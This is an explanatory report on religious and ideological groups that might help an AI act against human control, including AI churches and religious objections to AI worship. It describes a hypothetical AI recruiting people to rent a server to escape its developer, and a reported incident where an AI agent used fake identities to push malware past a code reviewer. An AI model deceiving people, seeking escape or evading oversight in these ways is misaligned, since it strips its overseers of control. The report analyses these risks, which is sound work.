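# Religious and ideological movements that might side with an AI system

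## What it means to side with an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, hold conversations and, as agents, carry out long tasks on the internet with little supervision. The companies that build them, the people who use them and the governments that regulate them expect to stay in charge, but not everyone wants that to last. The church Way of the Future set out to worship an AI. Successionists hold that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of life would be acceptable or good. Other people have become attached to a particular chatbot and resent what its maker does to it. None of this puts an AI beyond control, but if a system began to act against the people in charge of it, some of its admirers might take its side, and their help could matter.

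### Why a misaligned AI would need people

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A system can have aims in this sense without being conscious, as a chess program aims at checkmate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, describes two ways such aims arise. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

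The case for worrying about powerful AI systems concerns the resources they might seek. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for handling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. It draws on the researchers Omohundro and Bostrom for the point that gaining resources and staying in operation help with nearly any goal. Even a system with a harmless-sounding aim would therefore have a reason to acquire computers and avoid shutdown, and its developers would have a reason to stop it. This argument is theoretical, assumes a system that plans well, and includes no timeline.

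Researchers call the feared outcome loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some find it implausible. It would require very capable systems that tend to use their capabilities harmfully, in a setting that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. Human helpers would mostly affect that access and opportunity.

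An AI system is software on somebody's computers, so a person can do things for it that it cannot do itself. It has no bank account in its own name, and it cannot show a passport or carry a hard drive out of a building. Employees hold passwords and sign-off rights that it lacks. If a company or a court moved to shut it down, voters, lawyers and journalists who objected would make the shutdown politically harder.

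The size of these gaps changes from year to year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing. But the replication tests it charts used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models, so the gap has probably narrowed. Human help should matter most when a system is capable enough to use a server well but not to get one alone.

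Help works "against human control" when it makes the people responsible for a system less able to watch it, correct it or shut it down, and they have not agreed to this. An employee who steals a model for a rival company does not meet this definition, because control passes from some humans to others. Slow dependence, where people hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose the habit of deciding, may also turn out badly, but the phrase does not cover it because nobody involved has taken a side.

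### Four people open a server account

Suppose a misaligned AI could copy itself to a rented server where its developer can't see it or switch it off. The rental company asks for an identity document and a payment card. Four people each open an account for the AI.

Suppose an AI system tries to get four people to open a hosting account for it. It emails a bookkeeper posing as a small software firm, and she opens the account as part of what looks like ordinary freelance work. It tells a teacher that it is an AI and what the server is for, attaches his private photographs, and threatens to send them to his school. It gives a courier the same explanation but offers 3,000 dollars instead of making a threat. It gives a programmer only the explanation. He has come to think that the AI matters morally and that its developer has no right to delete it, so he opens the account and pays the bill himself.

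People who help an AI system differ in whether they know that an AI is behind the request, whether they know what the help is for, and why they help.

| Person | Knows an AI is behind the request | Knows what the help is for | Reason for helping | Kind of helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | No | No | It looks like ordinary work | Unwitting |
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | A threat | Coerced |
| Courier | Yes | Yes | Money | Paid |
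| Programmer | Yes | Yes | He thinks it right | Committed |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the story. A person is an unwitting helper if they don't know they are helping an AI, or don't know it is acting against human control. "Coerced" and "paid" describe only why someone helps, not what they know. If the courier had taken his 3,000 dollars from someone he believed to be a human client, he would be both paid and unwitting. "Committed" is narrower, covering only people who know they are helping an AI act against human control and do so because they think it is right.

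People can also have mixed motives. The programmer might accept 3,000 dollars as well, and the courier might be fond of machines. A sensible way to classify them is by what each would have done without the money. If the programmer would have opened the account anyway, he is a committed helper who also got paid.

A harder problem is how much the programmer has to know. Suppose the AI told him that it only needed a safe place to exist, then used the server to break into a bank. He is still a committed helper even though he did not know about the break-in, because the definition requires only that he knew he was putting the system beyond its developer's reach. He can be badly wrong about what the AI will do next, and wrong about whether it is misaligned at all. If the definition required more knowledge, almost no one would meet it, because a capable system could mislead its believers about almost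 everything else.

Someone who helps an AI system out of spite, hoping it will do damage, fits none of the four kinds unless they also think the damage is right, as some apocalyptic groups do.

When the accounts open, the AI has four equally useful servers. The differences between the helpers matter later, when someone tries to stop them or decide how much to blame them. One honest phone call would probably stop the bookkeeper, but the programmer would learn nothing new from it.

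### Believing, approving and acting

A person can believe that AI will take over, approve of its taking over, or act to bring it about, and none of these implies another. Many people who think a takeover plausible spend their careers trying to prevent it. A bookkeeper could help bring one about without holding any view on the matter. Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, has called succession to AI inevitable, which is a forecast, and has said that we should not resist it, which is a value judgement. Neither remark is an act that helps an AI system take over.

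*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a clear case of approval without action. It defends a peaceful transition to a world that AI systems dominate. Its central premise is that we should not discriminate against sophisticated minds because of the material they run on. It argues that the kind of mind a being has should decide whether it gets legal freedoms and a share in shaping the future. A reader could agree with the whole essay and still think it wrong to smuggle a system out of a laboratory, because the essay defends a transition that societies allow.

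Arguments of this sort rely on the idea of moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. On most views, a dog has moral status and a car does not, so beating a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas smashing a parked car wrongs its owner. People still disagree about whether any AI system has moral status or could have it. If one did, deleting it or running it in miserable conditions might wrong the system itself.

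But moral status does not settle who should have control. Children have moral status, yet adults decide where they live, and doctors may isolate patients who have a dangerous infection. So the programmer needs at least two further premises: that this AI is owed freedom from oversight as well as decent treatment, and that he is entitled to grant that freedom on his own authority. The second looks much weaker, because he cannot inspect the system's aims, relies mostly on what it tells him about them, and other people would bear the consequences if he were wrong.

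Distinguishing belief, approval and action also matters when estimating how many people might help an AI system. Counting everyone who expects or welcomes an AI takeover as a potential helper would make the estimate far too high.

### Three hard cases

Someone who campaigns for legal protection for AI is not a helper in the sense used here, because campaigning is an attempt to persuade human beings, who remain free to say no. An opinion piece in Salon (2025), for example, raised the question of whether conscious digital beings might have a right to sense the world directly, through telescopes and particle colliders, beyond what companies choose to feed them. Other campaigners might want AI systems to hold property and make contracts because they expect trade to be safer for humans than conflict. If a legislature agrees to such proposals, human institutions have changed the rules by their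 own procedures, wisely or not.

A misaligned AI might secretly write a campaign's material to block its own shutdown. A campaigner who doesn't know this is an unwitting helper, even though she sincerely believes what she says. If she finds out, sees that the aim is to put the system beyond its developer's reach, and carries on because she thinks the cause is just, she becomes a committed helper, though her leaflets may not change at all.

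An engineer who releases a model openly on principle has not thereby sided with an AI. An open-weight release publishes the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The release can't be undone, and the developer loses control over those copies. But no AI is behind the engineer's decision, he has no reason to think the model misaligned, and he wants to spread control among many people. He may still do more damage than the programmer. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a research team that publishes a biological model in the hope of saving lives and thereby gives would-be poisoners a tool. It also points out that where any one group can release a model, the least cautious group may decide for everybody. The engineer sides with an AI only if he knows that the model has been trying to get away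 from its developers and publishes it because he thinks it should be free. This is true whether or not the model asked him to. If it didn't ask, the first test becomes whether he knows that he is acting on an AI's behalf.

The last case is a user who begs a company not to retire a chatbot. She accepts that the company is in control and asks it to use that control differently. Now suppose the chatbot itself had urged her to write. She knows that an AI is behind the request, she knows what the letter is for, and she writes out of conviction, so her answers to all three tests match the programmer's. She is still not a committed helper, because the company can read her letter and refuse, so it loses no control. The three tests sort helpers into kinds, but whether someone is a helper at all depends on how the help affects human control. Under any definition, some cases between a letter and, say,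 a campaign of threats against the company's staff will be unclear.

### How ideological helpers entered the literature

Sotala (2018) gives an early statement of the risk in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a chapter published the following year. Most discussion at the time assumed that developers would try to contain an AI and that it would try to escape. Sotala observed that an AI under constant supervision, or on the run, might struggle to gather resources, and that its creators might release it voluntarily. He listed five kinds of reason: profit or competitive pressure, crime or terrorism, ethical or philosophical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperate circumstances, such as being close to death. The summary gives conviction a single line and attributes it to the creators, who already control the AI.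 It does not discuss outsiders, such as a programmer with a server account.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues broadened the range of people who might side with an AI system. They wrote that many groups may want to unleash AI systems or have them displace humanity, and named three motives: a wish to do harm, an ideological belief in technological acceleration, and a conviction that AI systems deserve the rights and freedoms of humans. They also predicted that people would form bonds with chatbots and that some would demand autonomy for them. Their evidence for the ideological motive is a handful of quotations from prominent figures, including Sutton. The quotations show that approval exists near the top of the field, but not that any of these men would help a system evade its developers.

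The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the idea in a short paragraph. Someone might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice or because they believe less human control would be desirable, and people with strong emotional attachments might seek to remove restrictions for ethical reasons. The report acknowledges significant uncertainty about how common such motives are and whether people who have them could act on them. It describes a misaligned system undermining control by itself as a more common concern.

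### The record so far

The best-documented attempt by an AI agent to obtain human help against the rules dates from July 2026, and it relied on disguise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it in its *Incident Report* (2026), published in August. AISI had set agents a hacking exercise, using seven models across 122 runs. It deliberately gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

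In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The project's maintainer, the volunteer who decides what goes in, had to approve the code before it could be added. The agent researched the maintainers, created false identities and used them to press for approval. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code contained malware. The agent altered the code, argued with Demir from one account, and then posted from a second account, posing as a satisfied user who had reviewed the code independently. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and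 confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

In the terms of the server example, the agent was trying to turn the maintainer into the bookkeeper. It could open accounts without help, and the only thing it needed a person for was approving the code. It might have succeeded with a few more false reviewers or a less patient student. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

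It is less clear how much this tells us about misaligned systems. The agent was pursuing the task AISI had set, but by means AISI had not authorised, and in some runs a faulty prompt indicated that no legitimate solution existed. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent treated the exercise as fiction in its reasoning. It found no real-world harm from the agent's actions.

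Neither AISI nor SC Media describes anyone who knew that an AI was behind the accounts and helped it anyway. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reviews the AISI case together with incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the same summer, and stresses that no one had specifically authorized the agents' actions. The nearest example of a volunteer is the person or group behind ChaosGPT in 2023. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that, a month after GPT-4's release, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and set it running as an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". ChaosGPT compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but made no real progress toward that goal. Because a person chose the goal and the system followed it, whoever was behind ChaosGPT was directing an AI rather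 than helping one with aims of its own.

The lack of committed helpers in these accounts offers little reassurance. The agent in the AISI case posed as human programmers, so the people it dealt with had no chance to knowingly side with an AI.

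## Worshipping AI as a god

People who regard an AI system as a god seem more likely than most to side with it knowingly. A few groups have used the word "god" about AI, but they mean different things by it, and most have left little evidence of any followers.

### What counts as worship

Worship here means that people credit something with divine powers, such as knowing everything or deciding everyone's fate, submit to its will over their own judgement, and express this in shared rituals. The rituals must be shared because this report covers movements rather than individuals who pray alone.

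Worship involves submission, which admiration lacks. A chess player may study an engine's games in awe and copy its moves, but she copies them because they win, and she would stop if the engine started losing. A person can also hope to benefit from a powerful AI without submitting to it. Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist (someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their biological limits), seems to do this. *Deus ex machina* (Solon, 2017) quotes him as expecting that an AI-based god "will actually exist and hopefully will do things for us".

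Religious metaphors are even more common. Elon Musk used one to warn about AI in 2014, when he said its developers were "summoning the demon". Some supporters of effective accelerationism, which aims to develop AI as fast as possible, call the movement a "meta-religion", but that label isn't evidence that anyone worships AI.

Submission is the aspect of worship most relevant to who would help a misaligned AI, because a person who takes an AI's words as commands might open a server account for it on request.

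### The history of Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered Way of the Future in California in 2015 as a nonprofit religious corporation. According to the state filing quoted by Solon, its mission was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society through understanding and worship of that Godhead. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes a similar description that Levandowski gave the US tax agency, in which the Godhead would come from "computer hardware and software".

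The church did almost nothing for two years. Its tax return for 2015 is on Siviq, a website that republishes the tax data of American nonprofits. The return lists Levandowski as dean, working five hours a week, and a secretary and a treasurer working three hours each, all unpaid. It shows no income, spending or assets, and the accountant entered "none" under charitable activities. The church filed the return on 31 October 2017, about a month after Solon's article appeared.

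By then Levandowski was in legal trouble. In February 2017 Google sued Uber, his new employer, and accused him of downloading 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May Uber threatened to fire him unless he cooperated with the case. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died. Uber fired him two weeks later. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest history of the church, is the source for this chronology.

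This timing made some people suspect that the church was a stunt. Its 2015 registration came more than a year before the lawsuit, so Levandowski can't have invented the church in response, but he wrote the bylaws and sought publicity while the case was running. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told The Revealer that only Levandowski could know his own motives, and that a public figure could start out sincere and become manipulative, or the other way round.

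Levandowski told Wired later in 2017 that what people were going to create "will effectively be a god", though not one that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He asked what else you would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* summarises his stated plans for a gospel called "The Manual", public worship ceremonies and probably a building.

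Probably none of this was ever built. According to The Revealer, the church existed only in registered paperwork and headlines. Siviq lists assets of $175,172 in 2019 but revenue of only one dollar that year. A congregation that met or collected donations would normally bring in more.

Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* reports that the church closed at the end of 2020, citing state and federal records that TechCrunch found. The Revealer places the closure in 2021, after Donald Trump had pardoned Levandowski, who was facing 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets. Levandowski said that the church's $175,172 went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, and that the George Floyd protests had inspired him. The tax data only partly support his account. Assets fell to zero in 2020, but recorded expenses that year were $33,674,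 and Siviq does not itemise them.

In November 2023, Anthony Levandowski announced in a Bloomberg interview that he was restarting his church of AI. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI* reported his claim that the new congregation had "a couple thousand people" building a spiritual connection between humans and AI. Business Insider and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeated the figure. All three relied on Levandowski's own remark, so they don't independently confirm the number.

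The Revealer's reporter looked for these people in 2024 and found a Reddit group with 342 members, including himself. Even if every account belonged to a separate believer, that is about a sixth of the claimed figure, and it was unclear whether Levandowski was involved. The group had a weekly prayer. One week's text came from the Infinite Backrooms, a collection of AI-generated conversations, and in it an AI voice described itself as a force that "the fragile illusions of control" could not contain. The moderator declined an interview, writing that "it tells me not to speak to the press". When asked whether "it" was his press team, he said no, though he may have been joking.

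Levandowski's press team also refused to talk, and he had announced nothing more about the church since its relaunch. A later article in the Croatian newspaper 24sata, *Želite li biti kućni ljubimac ili stoka?*, mentions no event after 2023 and notes that nobody had independently confirmed the membership figure. The article is undated and its publisher used AI to help write it, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, there is little reason to count Way of the Future as an active congregation in 2026. The membership figure, "a couple thousand", might refer to people who signed up for something online.

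### The argument for a peaceful handover

A small church can still have an influential argument, and parts of this one turn up among people who would never join. The church set out its beliefs on its website, which a forum thread titled *Way of the Future or artificial intelligence as a religion* reproduces. Put in order, and together with Levandowski's remarks to the press, they come to this:

1. A being far more intelligent than humans will come.
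2. It will take charge of the planet.
3. It will treat the people who befriended it early better than the rest.
4. So people should prepare a peaceful handover now.

The church defended premise 1 on scientific grounds and rejected the supernatural. It argued that intelligence doesn't require biology, so people will eventually recreate intelligence in machines and can then speed it up, copy it and improve it beyond human limits. Many AI researchers would agree that this is possible. The church called it inevitable, because the developers of such systems stand to gain so much that nobody can stop them. The incentive is real, but governments can sometimes block a technology despite such incentives. They have kept human reproductive cloning off the market for decades, although some people would surely pay for it.

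The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is also a problem for the church, which told people that everyone could and should help. If superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, believers can't help to bring it about. They can only affect how it arrives and how it behaves afterward, and the argument for that depends on the later premises.

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1. A government's scientific advisers usually know more than the minister, but the minister still decides. An AI would have to seize power or receive it from people. The church seems to have had the second in mind, since it wanted machines to have "a path for becoming in charge" as they became smarter. But a proposal to hand over control isn't evidence that humans are bound to lose it.

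A believer could reply that a capable enough system would take control regardless, and that surrendering politely is better than fighting and losing. This most serious version of the argument assumes that the system could defeat any opposition, but that its conduct after winning would still depend on how politely people had behaved beforehand. The argument then depends entirely on premise 3.

The church hoped the machines would treat humanity like "a beloved elder who created it". It also planned to record who had helped the transition and for how long, because it thought machines might need to know who was friendly to their cause. Levandowski described the choice more bluntly, as one between living as a pet and as livestock.

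An AI's aims come from its training, so there is no particular reason to expect a misaligned AI to share the human habit of repaying favours. The best case for premise 3 is that an AI that still needs people would want a reputation for treating its supporters well, so that others keep volunteering. However, that reason weakens as the AI needs people less, and an AI in charge of the planet would presumably need them very little.

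People who want to please a future AI also have to guess what it will reward. If there is a 2 per cent chance that it rewards its early supporters, there might equally be a 2 per cent chance that it rewards people who insisted on careful testing, perhaps because its developers trained it to value caution. If the rewards are the same size, the two chances cancel out, and nobody has much evidence that either is more likely. Blaise Pascal's argument that believing in God is a good bet has the same problem, because there are many possible gods and they want different things. The Revealer points out that an AI god might resent Levandowski himself for shutting down its church.

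Even if the church succeeded, being kept as pets by an AI looks bleak. Pets get food and medical care, but their owners decide where they live, whether they breed and often when they die. The European Academy of Religion and Society's *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past* compares the church's deity to the petty, hard-to-please gods of pagan Europe, and adds that those religions at least offered the possibility of a good afterlife.

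The conclusion, premise 4, includes the modest advice to think early about whether machines could have rights, which is sensible on many views. The dangerous part is the church's opposition to keeping machines "locked up/caged", which it compared to locking up a gifted child who might one day rebel. Parents have good grounds for expecting a child to turn out broadly like other people, which developers lack with a new kind of system. Developers restrict and test the system partly to find out what it will do, so a rule against restricting it removes the main way of learning whether the handover would be safe.

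### Would a believer help?

The church wanted a "peaceful and respectful transition" and asked supporters to spread the word, which is campaigning rather than helping an AI. The creed contains no instruction to smuggle an AI out of a laboratory. The church also told its followers that the change might take a very long time and that they should go back to work.

The creed would nonetheless give the programmer from the server example much of the justification he needs. If machines deserve rights, and if containing them is both futile and wrong, then opening an account for one starts to look like a decent thing to do. The promised record adds a different motive, the hope of good treatment later. A person who helps for that reason is to some degree working for a reward he has not yet received, and it is unclear whether he would still help an AI that kept no record of its friends.

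The record would be a hazard if the church ever compiled one, because a misaligned AI that obtained it would know which people to ask for help first.

The people who lead an AI religion can also be dangerous, whether or not the AI is ever built. A god that doesn't exist yet can't give orders, so anyone who obeys it is obeying whoever speaks for it. Keane was troubled that Levandowski had cast himself as the messenger, which put his voice on the same level as the god's, and that he hinted at consequences for people who opposed his church. On this view, the main risk to early followers of an AI religion would come from its founder.

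### Newer groups and texts by AI agents

Theta Noir, a collective co-founded by the artist and film-maker Mika Johnson, also awaits a future superintelligence, which it calls MENA. It mixes art, music and ritual and presents the coming AI as benevolent. This looks more like shared worship than anything Way of the Future managed. But MENA, like Levandowski's Godhead before it, has no power to command anyone today, and the doctrine is about welcoming it rather than carrying out its orders. It is also hard to tell how much of the group is a congregation and how much is an art project with an audience.

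Robotheism, an online creed, holds that God is artificial intelligence. This makes obedience a more pressing question, because a believer who thinks AI is already divine could treat an existing chatbot's answer as revelation. It is unclear whether many people do. Online engagement is a poor measure of belief, since people can watch a video about a creed, or argue with it, without belonging to it.

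The Church of Molt appeared in early 2026 around Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and its scriptures reportedly came from the agents themselves. One owner said his agent had set up the religion while he slept. Its tenets use the moulting of crustaceans as a metaphor for software that changes while its memory survives, and one of them is to serve without subservience. The "prophets" are agents, so their number doesn't show how many people believe. The authorship is also uncertain, because people configure these agents and can tell them what to write. Someone could use an agent to produce the same scripture as a joke that another agent might produce on its own.

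No outsider appears to have counted the human members of any of these groups, and none of the groups is known to have helped an AI act against human control. The Church of Molt shows that a machine can now supply the doctrine. Levandowski had to write his own creed and speak for a silent god. A founder today can question a system that answers at length, in whatever scriptural style he likes, and then tell his followers that the words are not his. This takes little effort, as the prayer from the Infinite Backrooms shows.

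### How readily people treat AI as godlike

Membership figures would not include people who give AI a kind of religious authority without joining a group. Psychologists have looked for this tendency, but the best-known experiments are several years old.

*God-like robots* (Spatola and Urbanska, 2020) reports two studies. In one, participants rated their positive and negative attitudes to AI, robots, gods, humans and other animals. A statistical grouping of the answers placed AI and robots with the gods, and humans with the other animals. In the other study, participants saw a word flash by too briefly to notice and then had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. They recognised religious words faster than neutral ones after seeing words for either divine or artificial beings.

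People seem to associate AI with God, which isn't surprising after a century of films about all-powerful computers. But recognizing one word faster after seeing the other doesn't show that people worship AI or would take orders from it.

*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, by Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright (2023), reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total. The researchers prompted some participants to think about God, then offered recommendations from humans or from AI on matters ranging from entertainment to mutual funds and dental procedures. Participants who had been thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, which weakens their preference for human advice. They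 found no support for the idea that AI benefits from seeming mysterious in the way God does.

If they are right, religious thoughts make AI more appealing only by lowering people's trust in other people. The participants were choosing a fund, not deferring to a machine god. Don Moore and colleagues also questioned the effect in the same journal in 2024. Neither set of experiments asked anyone to obey an AI against their own interests or its developers' wishes, which is the behaviour that would matter here. Both also drew on attitudes from before long conversations with chatbots became common, and such conversations could have made AI seem either more godlike or much less so.

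*Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, examines tweets in which people used that phrase unprompted by a researcher, for instance because a platform had shown them something they liked or had spread their work widely. Singler reads these tweets as signs that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways even in societies that call themselves secular. Many of the tweets are jokes, but her reading doesn't depend on their being sincere professions of faith. A video-maker whose income depends on a ranking system she can't inspect or appeal to is a little like a farmer praying for rain. But the video-maker flatters the algorithm because she wants views. If the platform replaced it, she would study the new one, and it is hard to imagine her taking risks to save the old one.

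Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, found similar ideas among the people who build and promote AI. His book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compares popular writing by figures such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian visions of the end of the world. In both, he finds unhappiness with the limits of earthly life and hope for a transformed world in which the saved receive new and better bodies. In the modern version, people escape death by copying their minds into machines.

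These authors mostly look forward to a higher state for humans, and the shared plot does not make them worshippers of AI. Someone who expects to live forever inside a computer wants AI to succeed for his own sake, and would have good reason to turn against a system that planned to keep the computers for itself. Established religions also object to all of these ideas because they regard worshipping a made thing as idolatry. Many people who want machines to inherit the future avoid that charge, because they have no interest in worship and argue from physics or ethics.

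## Why established religions reject AI as a god or moral authority

Jews, Christians and Muslims condemned idolatry long before computers existed. Idolatry means giving a made thing the worship or final authority that a religion reserves for God. The congregation that Way of the Future planned would be a clear example. But most believers who use AI want help with a sermon or a question about a holy day, and religious authorities judge those uses very differently.

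### The charge of idolatry

The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, has a short passage on people who turn to AI for meaning. Put in order, the argument is this:

1. People owe worship only to God, who made everything else and whom nobody made.
2. People made AI.
3. So anyone who worships AI gives a made thing what he owes to God.
4. Because AI is human work, he also ends up worshipping humanity.

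The first premise is an article of faith. The Vatican cites the ban on idols in the Book of Exodus and the story of the golden calf, a statue the Israelites made and worshipped while Moses was away, and offers no separate proof. The premise applies however intelligent the object is. Levandowski thought people would call a machine a god if it were intelligent enough, but a Christian can answer that it would only be a very intelligent created being. Christian tradition holds that angels, who are also created, have better minds than ours, and in the Book of Revelation an angel tells John to stop worshipping him.

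The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, took a similar view in June 2023. In *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, its delegates accepted that new technologies would surpass human ability in particular ways but declared that no technology could ever usurp God's power. They focused on God's power rather than worshippers' errors, and did not mention idolatry.

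The Vatican supports the premise that people made AI by pointing out that human minds design it, human writing trains it, human input prompts it and human labour keeps it running. If AI systems came to design their own successors, a later system might owe little to any particular person, but it would still be a made thing. *Image and Artifact*, a Christian statement on AI in 24 articles, places a machine at two removes from God because a creature made it, and by that reasoning a machine designed by another machine would be at three removes.

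The argument does not apply to gods that nobody on Earth claims to have built. Székely (2026), a sociologist writing for the Catholic news agency Zenit, describes the Turing Church, whose "operator God" runs our reality the way a system administrator runs a computer. A Catholic would still call this god false, but would need a different reason.

Older arguments against idols also relied on the idols' inability to speak. The idols of Psalm 115 have mouths but do not speak, and the golden calf in the Quran lows but cannot answer the people who worship it. Chatbots do answer. The Vatican concedes that AI can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so", and warns that it may therefore be more seductive than traditional idols. The objection to worshipping AI then depends mostly on where AI came from.

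The final step, that the worshipper of AI really worships humanity, is less clear. In the Vatican's words, humanity "becomes enslaved to its own work". Someone who treats a chatbot's answers as commands does give its developer a great deal of power over him, since the developer can change those answers with an update. But someone who worships a misaligned AI would be serving neither God nor the company, so it would be a mistake to tell him that he is only obeying engineers. The Vatican's phrase would still fit his case, since people can lose control of their own work.

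Pope Leo XIV has directed his warning more at the people who build AI. In May 2026 he published an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, on protecting the human person in an age of AI. According to Tim Higgins's Wall Street Journal report of 11 October 2026, reprinted in Mint as *AI has a god problem*, the pope drew comparisons with the Tower of Babel, which people in the Book of Genesis build towards heaven to secure their own power. He wrote of the temptation of "building a future that excludes God and reduces the other to a means", which an engineer could give in to without worshipping anything.

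### Using AI, obeying it and worshipping it

The Catholic and Southern Baptist texts leave room for a minister to use a chatbot for tasks such as tidying up the parish newsletter. They give reasons against asking it whether a divorced parishioner may remarry and passing on the answer as binding, and they rule out praying to it.

Both churches accept AI as a tool. The Vatican wants people to use it to complement human intelligence without replacing it, and the Southern Baptists wrote that people can harness it for human flourishing. The Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026) include one on digital technology in general. It approves of digital tools as aids to ministry, but adds that they cannot replace the personal ministry of pastors and members, and that churches should not baptise people or celebrate the Lord's Supper virtually. According to Misner (2026), in *SBC*,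 delegates adopted a resolution on the subject that June, though such resolutions do not bind individual churches. Jeremy Pierre, a member of the committee behind it, said the worry was about separating people from each other, which is a different objection from idolatry and would apply equally to video calls.

Sermons show how fine the line can be between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. In *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, Lacey (2026), a Baptist pastor in Brooklyn, describes writing his sermons by hand, then asking ChatGPT where the draft might confuse someone new to the faith. It once showed him that he had assumed everyone knew who the Pharisees were, and he made the changes himself. Evangelicals Now's *Should AI be used in sermons?* (2026) quotes James Burnett, the principal of Belfast School of Theology, on pastors who have ChatGPT write the whole sermon. Burnett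 takes from the reformer John Calvin the idea that a sermon becomes the Word of God only if the Holy Spirit is added to what the preacher says. He says an AI-generated sermon may sound eloquent but will lack power, a claim that nobody could test by comparing transcripts.

Another objection is about honesty. Sharon Hodde Miller, a pastor in North Carolina, argued at an online event that churches should not judge AI sermons only by whether they are accurate or helpful, because the preacher's integrity matters at least as much. A congregation usually assumes that the preacher has thought about what he is telling them, and even an atheist could object if that assumption were false.

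The Vatican holds that only a human person can be morally responsible, and quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev's remark that it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from people to machines. The Southern Baptists likewise wrote that humans alone bear moral responsibility for developing and using AI. On this view, a person who obeys a chatbot remains responsible for what he does, so the programmer in the server example could not excuse himself by saying that the AI told him to open the account. The argument doesn't show that a chatbot's advice is bad, since doctors are right to consult drug handbooks, which bear no responsibility either.

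The Vatican also makes a stronger claim, that people cannot seek "wisdom of the heart" from machines. By this it means a virtue that lets a person connect decisions with their consequences and see the whole of a situation. The claim that software could never do this depends on the Vatican's view that human thought involves more than any calculation, so it will mostly persuade people who already hold that view.

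Judaism has its own grounds for denying a machine final authority over religious law. In a story in the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic debate, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues over the purity of an oven. He works miracles to prove his point, and a voice from heaven declares him right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. If even a heavenly voice cannot overrule the rabbis, a program's record of being right gives it no authority over them, though they could still consult it.

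The golem, an artificial man of Jewish legend, raises a related question about who belongs to the community. In the Talmud, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. A chatbot would pass this test because it can reply. Zvi Ashkenazi, a rabbi who died in 1718, concluded that a golem could not count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. *Image and Artifact* calls the familiar tale of a golem in Prague largely a literary creation of the nineteenth century. Golems are servants in these stories, and nobody worships them.

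In Islam, worshipping an AI would be shirk, giving God partners, which the Quran treats as the gravest sin. Relying on an AI for religious guidance raises a separate concern. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's opinion on a point of Islamic law, often in reply to one person's question, and the scholar needs to know the legal sources and understand the questioner's circumstances. Székely lists apps that help Muslims memorise the Quran, such as Tarteel, and others, such as Ask AiDeen, that answer believers' questions from Quranic texts. A memorisation app is hard to object to on either ground, but an app that answers questions comes closer to a scholar's work, and a user may mistake a summary of some texts for a ruling on his own case.

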